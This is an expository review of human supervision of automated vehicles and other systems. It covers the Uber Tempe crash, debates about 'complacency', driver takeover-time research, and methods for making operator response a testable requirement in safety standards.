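On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is unusually informative about monitoring because an in-car camera recorded where the operator was looking.

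Uber required the operator to monitor the road and the automation, keep her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake, note unusual events on a tablet, and take control in an emergency. The last duty mattered a great deal because the system delayed and sometimes limited its braking in emergencies. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the system waited one second in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. If the collision was unavoidable after that second, the system slowed the car gradually instead of braking as hard as it could.

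The operator spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds. In the nearly 3 minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
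|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but does not classify her as one | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an imminent collision and suppresses braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the pedestrian and begin a response that prevented the crash. About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the operator had responded promptly when the system alerted her that it was disengaging, taking manual control 3 seconds later. But she had to notice the pedestrian herself, so a test of how quickly she answered takeover requests would have missed the problem.

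Uber also switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking, safeguards that did not depend on her attention, whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the pedestrian's movements, assuming that its sensors worked ideally. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 cases and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

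About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The second operator had sat in the passenger seat, watched the system on a laptop and noted events. Uber thought the new tablet made this work simple enough for the driver, and the change let it run more cars. The remaining operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and nobody sat beside her to notice if she looked away for other reasons.

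Inward-facing cameras in Uber's cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. When they did, they found operators breaking the company's ban on phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 such operators and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of this operator, who had completed the route 73 times.

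### Is "complacency" an explanation?

The NTSB described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Critics of that term argue that nobody can call monitoring inadequate without first saying how much would have been adequate. They also argue that the term sounds like an explanation but mostly serves to assign blame.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki wrote in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's article *Complacency*. A missed signal does not prove poor monitoring, because an operator with several things to watch cannot watch them all constantly. In the gauge experiment a fault lasted 10 seconds, so someone who glanced at a gauge every 20 seconds would catch about half of its faults. That might be the best they could do while also steering and managing fuel.

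The experiment is vulnerable to this objection. The researchers told participants to catch whatever the automation missed, but to focus on the joystick and the fuel, so it is hard to say that participants neglected the monitoring. Because both groups had the same instructions, the difference between them still shows that steady automation changes how people monitor, but it doesn't show that they monitor too little.

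*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides a standard for this kind of task. It assigns a penalty to each way participants could divide their attention and calculates the best strategy, which is the same however reliable the automation is. In earlier experimental data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty, which is evidence of real complacency. This evidence applies only to a laboratory task in which a researcher can set a penalty for each choice, and nobody has an equally clear figure for how often a driver should look at the road.

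Dekker and Hollnagel criticize the concept of complacency more harshly in *Human factors and folk models* (2004), where it is their main example of an everyday notion passing for science. They argue that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into things researchers can measure, that no evidence can refute it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. An investigator who infers complacency from a missed signal and then uses complacency to explain the missed signal is reasoning in a circle.

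In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated complacency as a matter of where operators direct their attention rather than a character flaw. They argued that an operator with several tasks shifts attention away from the automated one, and that researchers can observe this shift by recording where people look and comparing it with a standard. This largely answers the charge that the idea cannot be refuted. It would count against the theory if eye movements did not change with the automation's reliability, or changed just as much when people had no other task. Researchers must still define the standard in each case.

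The record of where the operator was looking explains the Tempe crash without any appeal to complacency. Calling her complacent adds the claim that reliable automation encouraged her to look away. A single crash cannot test that claim, because she might have watched the show in a less reliable car too.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor oversight among the contributing factors. Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, calls this surprising because the NTSB had accepted that people are very poor at monitoring automation. The criticism has merit, but the operator was streaming a television show against company rules, which is more than an ordinary lapse of attention. Uber had already caught 18 operators using phones and could have foreseen that another would.

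### Remedies for inattention

Attention prompts are the most familiar remedy in cars. In the test-track study by Victor and colleagues, prompts kept drivers' eyes on the road, but more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed. Prompts therefore work better against distraction than against a mistaken belief that the car will handle the situation.

Systems that monitor a driver's attention can measure the wrong thing or warn too late. When Cabrall and colleagues reviewed cars on the market in 2018, most systems inferred attention from the steering wheel or lane position, and only one maker used a camera facing the driver. Tesla's system first showed a message to hold the wheel, added beeps about 15 seconds later, and slowed the car after about 30 seconds. The operator in Uber's Tempe crash last looked at her phone for 5 seconds, less than the delay before Tesla's beeps. After the crash,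 Uber installed cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. The NTSB welcomed the change but did not measure its effect.

Planned manual periods return the task to operators so that they practise it and pay attention to it. Parasuraman and colleagues had people alternate between manual and automated control every 10 minutes. Automating one task generally helped people with the others, though the benefit faded with practice, and their performance did not suffer when they went back to manual control. But the short cycles evidently did not make them good supervisors, since they reported noticing only 25% to 50% of the deviations built into the automated tasks.

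The more relevant question is whether a period of manual control improves monitoring afterwards. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model of operators that reproduces established findings, including an effect of intermittently returning control to the operator. In traffic or in flight, unlike in a laboratory task, every planned handover also adds a chance of error.

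Adaptive automation adjusts in real time how much work the machine does, for example by taking on more when the operator is overloaded. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US nuclear regulator, found that this approach generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. It also helped operators recognise failures, which is the purpose of a monitoring duty, and recover from them, but research on this point is limited.

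Seeded failures are artificial faults used to keep operators watching. The main evidence for them is the gauge experiment, in which varying the automation's reliability improved detection more than any other measure discussed here. However, those participants saw between two and seven missed faults every 10 minutes, and it is not clear how few would be enough. A control room could safely display a false reading if the crew could not act on it by mistake, but a car cannot safely simulate a failure to detect a pedestrian.

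Training alone seems to be a weak safeguard. The Tempe operator had completed a three-week programme that covered the system's limitations, and Uber's trainees practised scanning for jaywalkers on a closed course with motorised dummies. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects both experts and novices and that simple practice does not remove it. In the test-track study, explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent the crashes.

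A designer can also avoid giving anyone the job of monitoring. Cabrall and colleagues put this first among six groups of solutions, yet fewer than about 5% of the studies they surveyed recommended it. Banks and colleagues (2018), who did recommend it, watched people drive Teslas on real roads, saw signs of complacency and overtrust, and suggested that a person should either be driving or not be driving. Removing the monitoring role gives up whatever benefit partial automation brings, and it works only if the machine can operate without supervision. If it cannot, a backup such as Volvo's emergency braking at least keeps working when the operator's attention fails.

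### A clause that says only "the operator shall monitor"

Such a clause assigns a duty without making it likely that anyone will perform it. Uber's rules were more specific, since they prescribed where operators kept their hands and banned phones, but they still failed because the company hardly checked whether operators followed them. A useful clause would have to state what the operator must detect, how long they may look away, how long a watch may last, what other tasks they may have, and who verifies all this in service.

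The time available to prevent a crash limits how long a driver can safely look away. In the earlier cruise control example, the driver has 6 seconds before a collision and needs 3 of them to decide, reach the brake and slow the car, which leaves 3 seconds for detection. If recognising the danger takes 1.5 seconds once the driver is looking, a glance away that begins as the fault occurs can last no more than 1.5 seconds. A driver who looks away for longer may be obeying the instruction to monitor and still be unable to prevent the crash.

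Operators will not monitor perfectly even when a standard defines their monitoring duties precisely, so the safety assessment has to include cases where the operator notices a signal too late or not at all. If a single missed signal can kill someone, the design needs another safeguard that does not depend on the operator's attention.

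## How long does a person need to take over safely?

No single takeover time is safe for every driver and situation. In experiments, drivers make their first deliberate input an average of about 3 seconds after a takeover request, but some take more than 20 seconds when nothing is urgent. Drivers also take longer to regain steady control than to first touch the brake. The evidence is most extensive for cars, especially at Level 3, where drivers may be reading or playing a game when the request comes.

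### Inside a takeover experiment

In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator, lets the automation drive and does another task until the system makes a takeover request. The request comes a set time before a hazard, and that interval is called the time budget.

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!"*, ran an influential version with 32 BMW employees. They told the drivers that the automation was flawless and needed no monitoring, and gave them a visual task on a screen. After about 14 minutes on a simulated motorway, the car in front swerved aside and revealed a crash in the driver's lane. At that moment, a tone and an icon signalled the takeover request, with 5 or 7 seconds left before impact. A second group drove manually and encountered the same crash without warning.

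### When the clock stops

Researchers agree that takeover time starts at the request, but they differ on when it ends. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) found two main practices in their review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. Some researchers measure until the driver is physically ready, with hands on the wheel or a button pressed, while others measure until the driver first deliberately steers or brakes. Gold and colleagues set the threshold for deliberate action at 2 degrees of steering-wheel angle or 10% of brake-pedal travel, because smaller movements only steady the car. Many later studies used the same thresholds.

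Measured takeover time can more than double depending on whether it ends when the driver presses the takeover button or when the driver regains control of the car. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (2022), drivers pressed the button after 3.12 seconds on average. They needed another 3.89 seconds on average, and 21.20 in one case, to regain control, which brings the average total to about 7 seconds. The BSI definition of takeover time does not settle which endpoint to use, since it accepts a switch that turns the automation off as well as the pedals and the wheel.

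The 2026 review measures takeover time up to the first deliberate input. One reason is that the time people take to position their hands and feet hardly changes between scenarios, so it is a poor measure of how difficult a takeover was.

### Averages and the slow drivers behind them

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pools the largest collection of results, from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Each describes a group of drivers in one experimental condition, so individual drivers must have varied even more. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

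Takeover times are shorter on the road than in simulators. The 2026 review cites Favarò and colleagues' analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ran from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. They present the gap as a difference between real cars and simulators, but the people probably differed too. Manufacturers' road tests usually employ trained drivers whose job is to watch the road, as Uber's operator in Tempe was meant to, while many simulator participants are looking at a screen. The 1.14-second average is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a car owner who is reading could take over.

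An average takeover time also can't show how long the slowest drivers take. Most people respond fairly soon, but a few take much longer. If nine drivers take over in 2.5 seconds and a tenth driver takes 12, the average is 3.45 seconds, about half of a 7-second time budget, even though one of the ten exceeds it.

Zhang and colleagues found that groups with longer average takeover times also had a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82). A long average therefore suggests that some people take much longer, but it can't be used to work out how often someone takes 15 seconds. The averages also exclude participants who never responded. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to set a general guideline for a safe time budget.

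### Fast takeovers can be poor ones

Gold and colleagues found that drivers with less time acted sooner. This table gives the group averages, with the accelerations that drivers produced by braking and swerving:

| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Acceleration, after automation | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
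| Acceleration, driving by hand throughout | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

The faster responses were generally worse. Three drivers in the 5-second group stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder, and the group as a whole checked their mirrors and blind spot less. Even with 7 seconds, only a minority of those who changed lanes looked over their shoulder, so the others could have hit a car in their blind spot.

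Drivers coming out of automation braked and swerved two to three times as hard as people who had been driving manually throughout. This result is stronger than the difference in acceleration between the 5-second and 7-second groups, which could easily be chance because only 28 drivers remained in that analysis. Other experiments found a similar effect of time budget, though. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* also found that drivers with less time reacted faster and controlled the car more violently.

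Drivers also take longer when they have more time. In the studies that compared a short time budget with a long one, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer to take over with the long budget. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so. When people have time, they check their mirrors or adjust their seat before they take the wheel. A short takeover time may therefore reflect an emergency rather than good design, and a time measured under one budget does not necessarily hold under another.

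Most experiments have put drivers under time pressure. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) instead had 26 people resume control on a simulated motorway with no hazard ahead, after either monitoring the system or reading a newspaper. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Those who had been reading were slower and varied more. According to *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, a later paper by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, having no time pressure typically adds 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on what else the driver is doing.

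One driver took 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent, and might have been much quicker with a crash ahead. The figure is a sensible guide for planned handovers, such as leaving a motorway, but not for emergency ones, which should be far rarer. Eriksson warns that a lead time of 7 seconds, borrowed from emergency studies, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly during a routine handover and endanger the people around them.

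### Recovery after the first input

A driver's first deliberate input may be to brake, before they know what is in the next lane. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) cites an experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake and then did nothing else to avoid the collision.

Estimates of full recovery are much longer than takeover times. Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025), in *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, collect several of them:

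- Drivers need roughly 6 to 10 seconds to build up an adequate picture of the traffic and prepare a manoeuvre.
- In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers typically resumed control 10 to 15 seconds after the automation disengaged, and some needed up to 40 seconds to regain stable control.
- Switching from another task back to driving can make the driving less stable for up to 5 minutes, according to work by Xu and colleagues.

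These figures are compatible because they measure different things. A driver may know where the surrounding cars are after 8 seconds and still be weaving slightly half a minute later. The weaving matters less on an empty, straight road, where the driver has time to recover, than at the start of roadworks.

Urgency seems to make drivers react sooner but take longer to get the car under control. In the obstacle-avoidance study, the second effect was larger, so takeovers took longer overall in more urgent situations. A test that measured only the time to the driver's first input would therefore rate the urgent case as better.

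Most evidence that people drive poorly after using automation comes from simulators. For *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues studied 17 drivers on a test track because nobody knew how far the simulator findings applied to real roads.

### What slows a driver down

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which comes closer to isolating a cause than comparing one laboratory with another. Some comparisons rest on five or fewer studies:

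| Comparison | Added to average takeover time | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Request by visual signal only, instead of sound or vibration | 1.41 s | Five or fewer |
| Holding a device, instead of having free hands | 1.33 s | More than five |
| Eyes closed, instead of alert with no other task | 1.19 s | Five or fewer |
| First takeover, instead of second | 1.00 s | More than five |
| Request the driver could not anticipate | 0.54 s | Five or fewer |
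| Other traffic, instead of an empty road | 0.49 s | Five or fewer |
| Visual task with free hands, instead of no task | 0.29 s | More than five |

Drivers take far longer to take over when they are holding a phone than when they are watching a film on a fixed screen. Moving the arms back to the wheel takes longer than perceiving and understanding the request, which is why Zhang and colleagues would forbid handheld tasks wherever a takeover could be urgent. Takeover is also slow when the request is purely visual, because a driver looking elsewhere can miss it.

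Traffic affects the quality of a takeover as well as its speed. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, put 57 drivers through nine takeovers each, with a 7-second time budget, three densities of traffic and three levels of a memory task. Nobody crashed, but in denser traffic drivers braked and steered harder, came closer to a collision and felt more pressed for time. The memory task also brought drivers closer to a collision but did not reliably change how hard they braked or steered.

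The evidence on fatigue is thinner, partly because many studies do not record how drowsy their participants were. In an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues that gave drivers 5 seconds to take over, fatigued drivers braked harder, chose worse paths and had a higher risk of crashing than alert ones. Taking over is harder still for people woken from sleep. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025) gave such drivers 30 seconds, after which the simulated car stopped by itself.

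Studies disagree on whether older drivers take longer to take over. Li and colleagues found that older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, against 3.61 for younger ones. Körber and colleagues found no significant difference, and neither did Zhang and colleagues when they pooled six studies, some with age gaps of around 50 years. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but they may compensate by driving more cautiously or by getting less absorbed in other tasks. Li and colleagues also measured the difference in a situation of low urgency, so it may partly reflect how soon people chose to act.

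Age may be a poor proxy for the abilities a driver needs to take over safely. In *Highly automated driving* (2025), working memory best predicted a successful takeover, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience.

### Practice, volunteers and simulators

Drivers respond one second faster in their second takeover than in their first, which complicates results across the field. In 92 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, the same people took part in several conditions, so many of the averages include practised responses. Someone whose car makes one urgent request a year does not get that practice.

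Experiments also leave little time for attention to drift. In the 2025 study by Liang and colleagues, each takeover request came after 30 to 60 seconds of automated driving, and in Eriksson and Stanton's study after 30 to 45 seconds. Gold and colleagues waited about 14 minutes and tested each driver once, which is more realistic but yields much less data. Even their participants had already seen a request during a familiarisation drive.

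Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Participants can't be hurt in a simulated crash, so they may feel less need to hurry and take longer to take over. Practising takeovers and expecting them shorten takeover times. It is unclear which effect is larger, so the direction of a finding, such as that using a handheld device slows takeover, is more trustworthy than the exact number of seconds.

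The volunteers are also a narrow group. The BMW employees in the 2013 experiment were 28 years old on average, and simpler simulators tend to be at universities, where the participants are often students.

### Failures without a request

All these times assume that the system issues a takeover request. In a silent failure it issues none, so the total also includes the time the driver takes to notice the problem. A driver who looks up from a phone every 10 seconds may need up to 10 seconds just to notice it.

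Zhang and colleagues found that a takeover request shortened the average response time by 0.58 seconds. This probably understates the value of a request, because experiments without one tended to use supervised automation, where drivers were already supposed to be watching, and because the average excluded drivers who never noticed the hazard.

A request can also come too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real vehicles in situations that made them drift out of their lane. On average, one car issued its request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who waited for the request and then took the average 2.72 seconds to respond would act more than 2 seconds after the car had crossed the line. A takeover requirement should count this as a silent failure, even though the system made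 a request.

### How much time should a request allow?

Experimenters most often give drivers seven seconds to take over, although Gold and colleagues, whose work popularized that figure, found that drivers still performed poorly with it. The studies in the 2026 review recommend 5 to 15 seconds. Hua and colleagues conclude that no takeover time is universally accepted. They consider 10 seconds usually comfortable in light traffic with an undemanding task, but say a sudden obstacle or an absorbing game may call for 12 to 15 seconds or more. UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping, requires at least 10 seconds.

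An adaptive time budget would vary with the driver and the situation:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer, the time left for the manoeuvre after the first deliberate input, is usually the larger part of the time budget. Liang and colleagues calculate an average buffer of 6.00 seconds and an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds from the budgets that earlier studies recommended.

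Two hypothetical drivers illustrate the argument for adapting the time budget to the driver. One is watching the road and will take over in 2 seconds, and the other is typing on a laptop and will need 6. A fixed budget of 7 seconds leaves the first driver 5 seconds to change lanes and the second driver 1. To give both drivers 5 seconds, the system must request takeover 7 seconds ahead for the first and 11 seconds ahead for the second.

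In their 2025 simulator study, Liang, Calvert and van Lint found that buffers of 5 to 6 seconds worked best, with little difference between the two. They propose adding 6.35 seconds to predicted takeover times of 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds to longer ones. On average, this rule came 13% closer than a fixed 7 seconds to the time budgets drivers said they would have liked.

That is weak evidence that the rule improves safety. Every driver had a 7-second budget, so only those who took over within about a second had a 6-second buffer. They may have done better because they were more skilled or alert, not because of the buffer. No participant experienced an adaptive budget, and matching preferences doesn't show that the rule would reduce crashes. The rule also oddly gives a driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds a budget of 9.35 seconds, but a slightly slower driver, at 3.1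 seconds, only 8.40.

Adaptive budgets also depend on predicting how long a particular driver will take. According to the 2026 review, data from sensors in the wheel and pedals are well-tested predictors, while measures of visual attention and mental state are less established. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (2025) adds that takeover times can differ between people doing the same task. If the predicted time is too short, the driver who most needs time gets less of it, so part of the buffer has to cover prediction errors.

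According to the 2026 review, outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond the predicted takeover time, then decline when it becomes too long. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm, or go back to what they were doing. In one experiment with two-stage warnings, drivers paid more attention to their other task when the interval was 9 seconds than when it was 7.

The evidence for the downward half of the curve is limited. Liang and colleagues sketched it qualitatively rather than fitting it to data, and they expect safety mostly to level off while comfort and efficiency decline. In another study, older drivers preferred a budget of 45 seconds to one of 15. A minimum budget is therefore easier to justify than a maximum. A two-stage design might avoid the conflict by giving early notice that a takeover is coming and a later signal to act.

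A long takeover budget requires the system to predict when it will reach its limits. At 120 km/h a car covers 333 metres in 10 seconds, so a 10-second budget would require it to recognise a blocked lane from that distance. The system can anticipate a motorway exit on its map that far ahead, but not a car that suddenly cuts in from the next lane. Liang and colleagues intend adaptive budgets mainly for situations that are not time-critical. When the hazard is 2 seconds away, the average driver's first input comes too late, and the car has to begin braking or steering by itself.

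## How can a standard turn operator response into a testable requirement?

A standard can make operator response testable by limiting how often operators may act too late. For each hazard, the manufacturer compares the time operators need with the time they have, and shows that they almost never run out of time. Nuclear and process plants already credit operator action partly on this basis, and Sherry and Bashatah want regulators to certify other near-autonomous systems in a similar way. The comparison works well for finding hazards that no operator could handle, but it is much harder to use it to prove that operators will succeed 999 times in 1,000.

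### One hazard at a time

Sherry and Bashatah's proposal has four steps:

1. Identify the hazards.
2. For each hazard, find the shortest, most likely and longest time available.
3. Show, across a range of scenarios, that the time required plus a margin is less than the time available.
4. Approve the design for that hazard only if the probability of late completion is below a threshold. They suggest 0.1%.

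For the cruise control that loses track of a slower car in a bend, the manufacturer might find that drivers have at least 3 seconds to respond, usually 6 and at most 12 (invented figures). It would then test many combinations of driver, speed and road, and count the runs in which the car does not slow in time. If that happened in 12 of 10,000 runs (0.12%), the design would fail for this hazard, even if it passed for every other.

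The proposal leaves some things open. Sherry and Bashatah don't give a size for the margin, and a standard would also have to say whether a driver who finishes inside the margin counts as late. Nor do they derive the 0.1% from how often a hazard arises or how much harm it does. If a hazard arises once in 1,000 hours and operators are late 0.1% of the time, an accident follows about once in a million hours. That might be tolerable for a dented bumper but not for an airliner. A better rule would calculate the threshold for each hazard:

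permitted probability of late completion = tolerable accident rate ÷ rate at which the hazard arises

In the earlier airliner example, this calculation allowed the operator one failure in 10,000 faults, which is ten times stricter than 0.1%.

A time limit also needs a starting point, which rule-writers can easily leave out. In January 2008, a reviewer of draft guidance on manual actions for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, asked of a 30-minute limit, "Less than 30 minutes from what?" The reviewer wanted to know whether the clock started with the event or with the crew's first indication of it. Sherry and Bashatah met the same problem when they used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to turn a user manual into procedure steps. The steps lacked triggers, so a driver could not tell from them when to "take over immediately".

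### Cues and practice

A manufacturer needs an estimate of how long operators take before it can run any comparison. *Analyzing Standard Operating Procedures (SOPs) Using Model-Based Systems Engineering Diagrams* (Bashatah, Sherry and colleagues, 2021) splits a procedure into steps and gives each step its own range of times. The range depends on how often the operator performs the step and on the cue that prompts it. The best cue is in view, stands out from any clutter and has a label that matches the action, and cues get worse as they lose these qualities. If there is no cue, the operator has to remember the step.

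These are their times, in seconds, for a cue that is in view and stands out but has a label that does not match the action:

| How often the operator performs the step | Shortest | Most likely | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 0.03 | 0.08 | 2 |
| Once a month | 0.03 | 1 | 2 |
| Once every six months | 0.05 | 3.5 | 62 |
| Once a year or less | 0.06 | 121 | 350 |

With a matching label, the longest time is 1.5 seconds. This matters a great deal for interventions, because an operator who supervises reliable automation rarely intervenes. Designers can make a rare failure more familiar only through training, but they can also improve its label.

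A computer then simulates the procedure many times. In each run, it draws a duration for every step and a value for the time available, then calculates whether the operator finishes in time. In one example from Bashatah and colleagues, the operator was late in 23% of runs. A designer who got that result would change the procedure or the display and run the simulation again.

Some of the times look doubtful. The most likely time for a rare step with a visible but badly labelled cue is 121 seconds, while the longest time for a step with no cue is 120 seconds. A badly labelled cue may be worse than none, but a regulator would want to see evidence for that. The 0.08 seconds for a daily step is shorter than an ordinary human reaction to a light or a sound, so it makes sense only if the operator anticipates the step.

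### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the time people need to deal with a hazard has a median of 3 seconds and follows a lognormal distribution, meaning the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. Most people finish near the median, but a few take much longer. With a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, one person in 20 needs more than 6.8 seconds.

If people always have 10 seconds to respond, about 0.8% will be late, even though the average person needs only 3.4 seconds. This is eight times the suggested threshold of 0.1%. The figure comes from dividing the natural logarithm of 10 ÷ 3 (the time limit over the median response time), which is 1.204, by 0.5, the standard deviation of the log response times. The result puts the limit 2.41 standard deviations above the mean on the log scale. Reducing the late share to 0.1% requires a limit 3.09 standard deviations above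 the mean, or about 14 seconds.

The time available usually varies too. Suppose it is also lognormal, with a median of 10 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.3, so that nine windows in ten last between about 6 and 16 seconds. If the two times vary independently, their combined log standard deviation is the square root of 0.5² + 0.3², which is 0.58. Dividing 1.20 by this larger figure gives only 2.06 standard deviations, so 1.9% of people are late.

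Dense traffic can shorten the time available and slow the driver's response, so the two times may not vary independently. A correlation of −0.5 between their logarithms, meaning that slow responses tend to occur when little time is available, more than doubles the figure again.

| Time available | Probability of late completion |
|---|---|
| Always 10 s | 0.8% |
| Always 14 s | 0.1% |
| Median 10 s, varying independently | 1.9% |
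| Median 10 s, often short when responses are slow | 4.3% |
| Median 18 s, varying independently | 0.1% |

The operator's median response time is 3 seconds in every row, so a standard that specified only a typical response time could not distinguish between these designs.

Haworth, Feary and Mumaw wrote *Response Timing* for an aviation working group after Asiana flight 214 crashed at San Francisco in 2013, when the low-airspeed warning came about 11 seconds before impact. They recommend a simpler test for low-airspeed alerts in airliners, which would measure how long crews take to respond and use the 95th percentile instead of the mean. In the worked example, a 6.8-second window would pass this test, although 5% of people would be late. But Haworth and colleagues would also add the time the machine needs, perhaps at its worst case. A large engine may take more than 30 seconds to build up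 thrust, so this could add far more margin than the choice of percentile removes.

US airworthiness rules may already require much of this. Under one rule, procedures must allow for any time delays "that may reasonably be expected in service". Haworth and colleagues read this as covering the crew, the equipment and the aircraft, but the FAA's flight test guide applies it only to the pilot.

### Three thousand trials without a late response

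To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that operators respond late less than 0.1% of the time, a manufacturer needs about 3,000 trials with no late responses. If the true rate were 0.1%, the operator would have a 99.9% chance of responding on time in each trial. The chance of *n* on-time responses in a row would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 2,995 trials.

The trials have to be independent, so in practice about 3,000 people would each have to face the hazard once. Testing 30 people 100 times would mostly show how well those 30 people perform with practice. Three thousand people is about two-thirds of the total in all the takeover studies Zhang and colleagues pooled, and this test covers only one hazard. For the failure rate in the airliner example, one in 10,000, the manufacturer would need about 30,000 people.

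Good designs would often fail such a test. If operators were late only 0.05% of the time, half the permitted rate, there would still be a 78% chance of at least one late response in 2,995 trials. The manufacturer could plan a test that allows one late response, but it would need about 4,740 trials. In an experiment of more usual size, sixty people all responding in time would show only that the rate is probably below 5%.

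Simulation avoids the cost of recruiting people, but simulated runs are not trials because they add no evidence about how long people take to respond. Running a million of them only makes the calculation more precise. If a simulation assumes a log standard deviation of 0.5 and the true value is 0.6, then 0.5% of responses will be late with the 14-second window in the worked example, instead of 0.1%. An experiment with 60 people could easily miss a difference of that size.

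The time available to respond is easier to sample than the operator's response time, at least in aviation. Airlines already record flight data, which Haworth and colleagues suggest using to measure how the available time varies in service. A manufacturer could combine thousands of these records with a much smaller set of measured responses, though the data would still be weakest for the slowest responses.

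### Hazards that leave no time

A manufacturer can show without testing volunteers that an operator cannot succeed. Sherry and Bashatah examined 48 crashes of vehicles with some automation, 35 of which had usable data. Ten of those 35 were rear-end collisions. In three, the driver could have avoided the crash by braking harder. In the other seven, the car was going too fast or the hazard appeared too late. The car would have had to slow at more than 0.7 g (0.7 times the acceleration of gravity), and Sherry and Bashatah concluded that no intervention was possible.

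The sample is small and contains only crashes, so it doesn't show how often drivers in general have too little time. Sherry and Bashatah also left out some crashes because the driver never acted, which probably removed cases of inattention. Some cars can brake harder than 0.7 g on dry asphalt, and a driver who cannot stop may still be able to change lanes. In the rear-end crash they describe in detail, the only automation listed is a forward collision warning, so the driver was presumably driving, not supervising. Even so, if the analysis of the seven cases is right, a driver paying closer attention at the last moment could not have prevented those crashes by braking.

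A standard should therefore give no credit for the operator when even a fast response would come too late, and should require the machine to handle the hazard. A machine with the same brakes may need to act before the hazard appears. Suppose a car travels at 100 km/h and can brake at 0.7 g, and a stationary car comes into view ahead. The stopping distance is 56 metres, plus the distance covered before the brakes go on. The driver here needs 2.5 seconds to start braking, as in the first cruise control example, and the machine needs 0.3:

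| Distance at which the stationary car comes into view | Who can stop in time |
|---|---|
| More than 126 m | Driver or machine |
| 65 to 126 m | Machine only |
| Less than 65 m | Neither |

Automatic braking is enough in the middle row, but in the last row the car must already be travelling more slowly. If its sensors or the road limit its view to 50 metres, it should go no faster than about 87 km/h. Making the automated system responsible for a hazard can therefore require a speed limit or a longer following distance as well as quicker braking.

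Haworth and colleagues reach a similar rule for aircraft. They suggest automation that acts early, or an alert for an earlier event such as an unstable approach, if qualified crews cannot respond in time.

### Credit for the crew of a nuclear plant

The nuclear industry has had criteria for safety-related operator actions since the 1970s. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) allowed a safety analysis to rely on an operator's action only if the design passed certain time tests. Otherwise, the plant needed automatic protection or a redesign.

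A later edition of this standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, sets minimum time intervals that the plant's design must provide before any operator action can be credited. According to GlobalSpec's summary, engineers should not use those intervals to estimate how long operators actually take. This restriction guards against the mistake airliner manufacturers seem to have made with the three-second reaction time.

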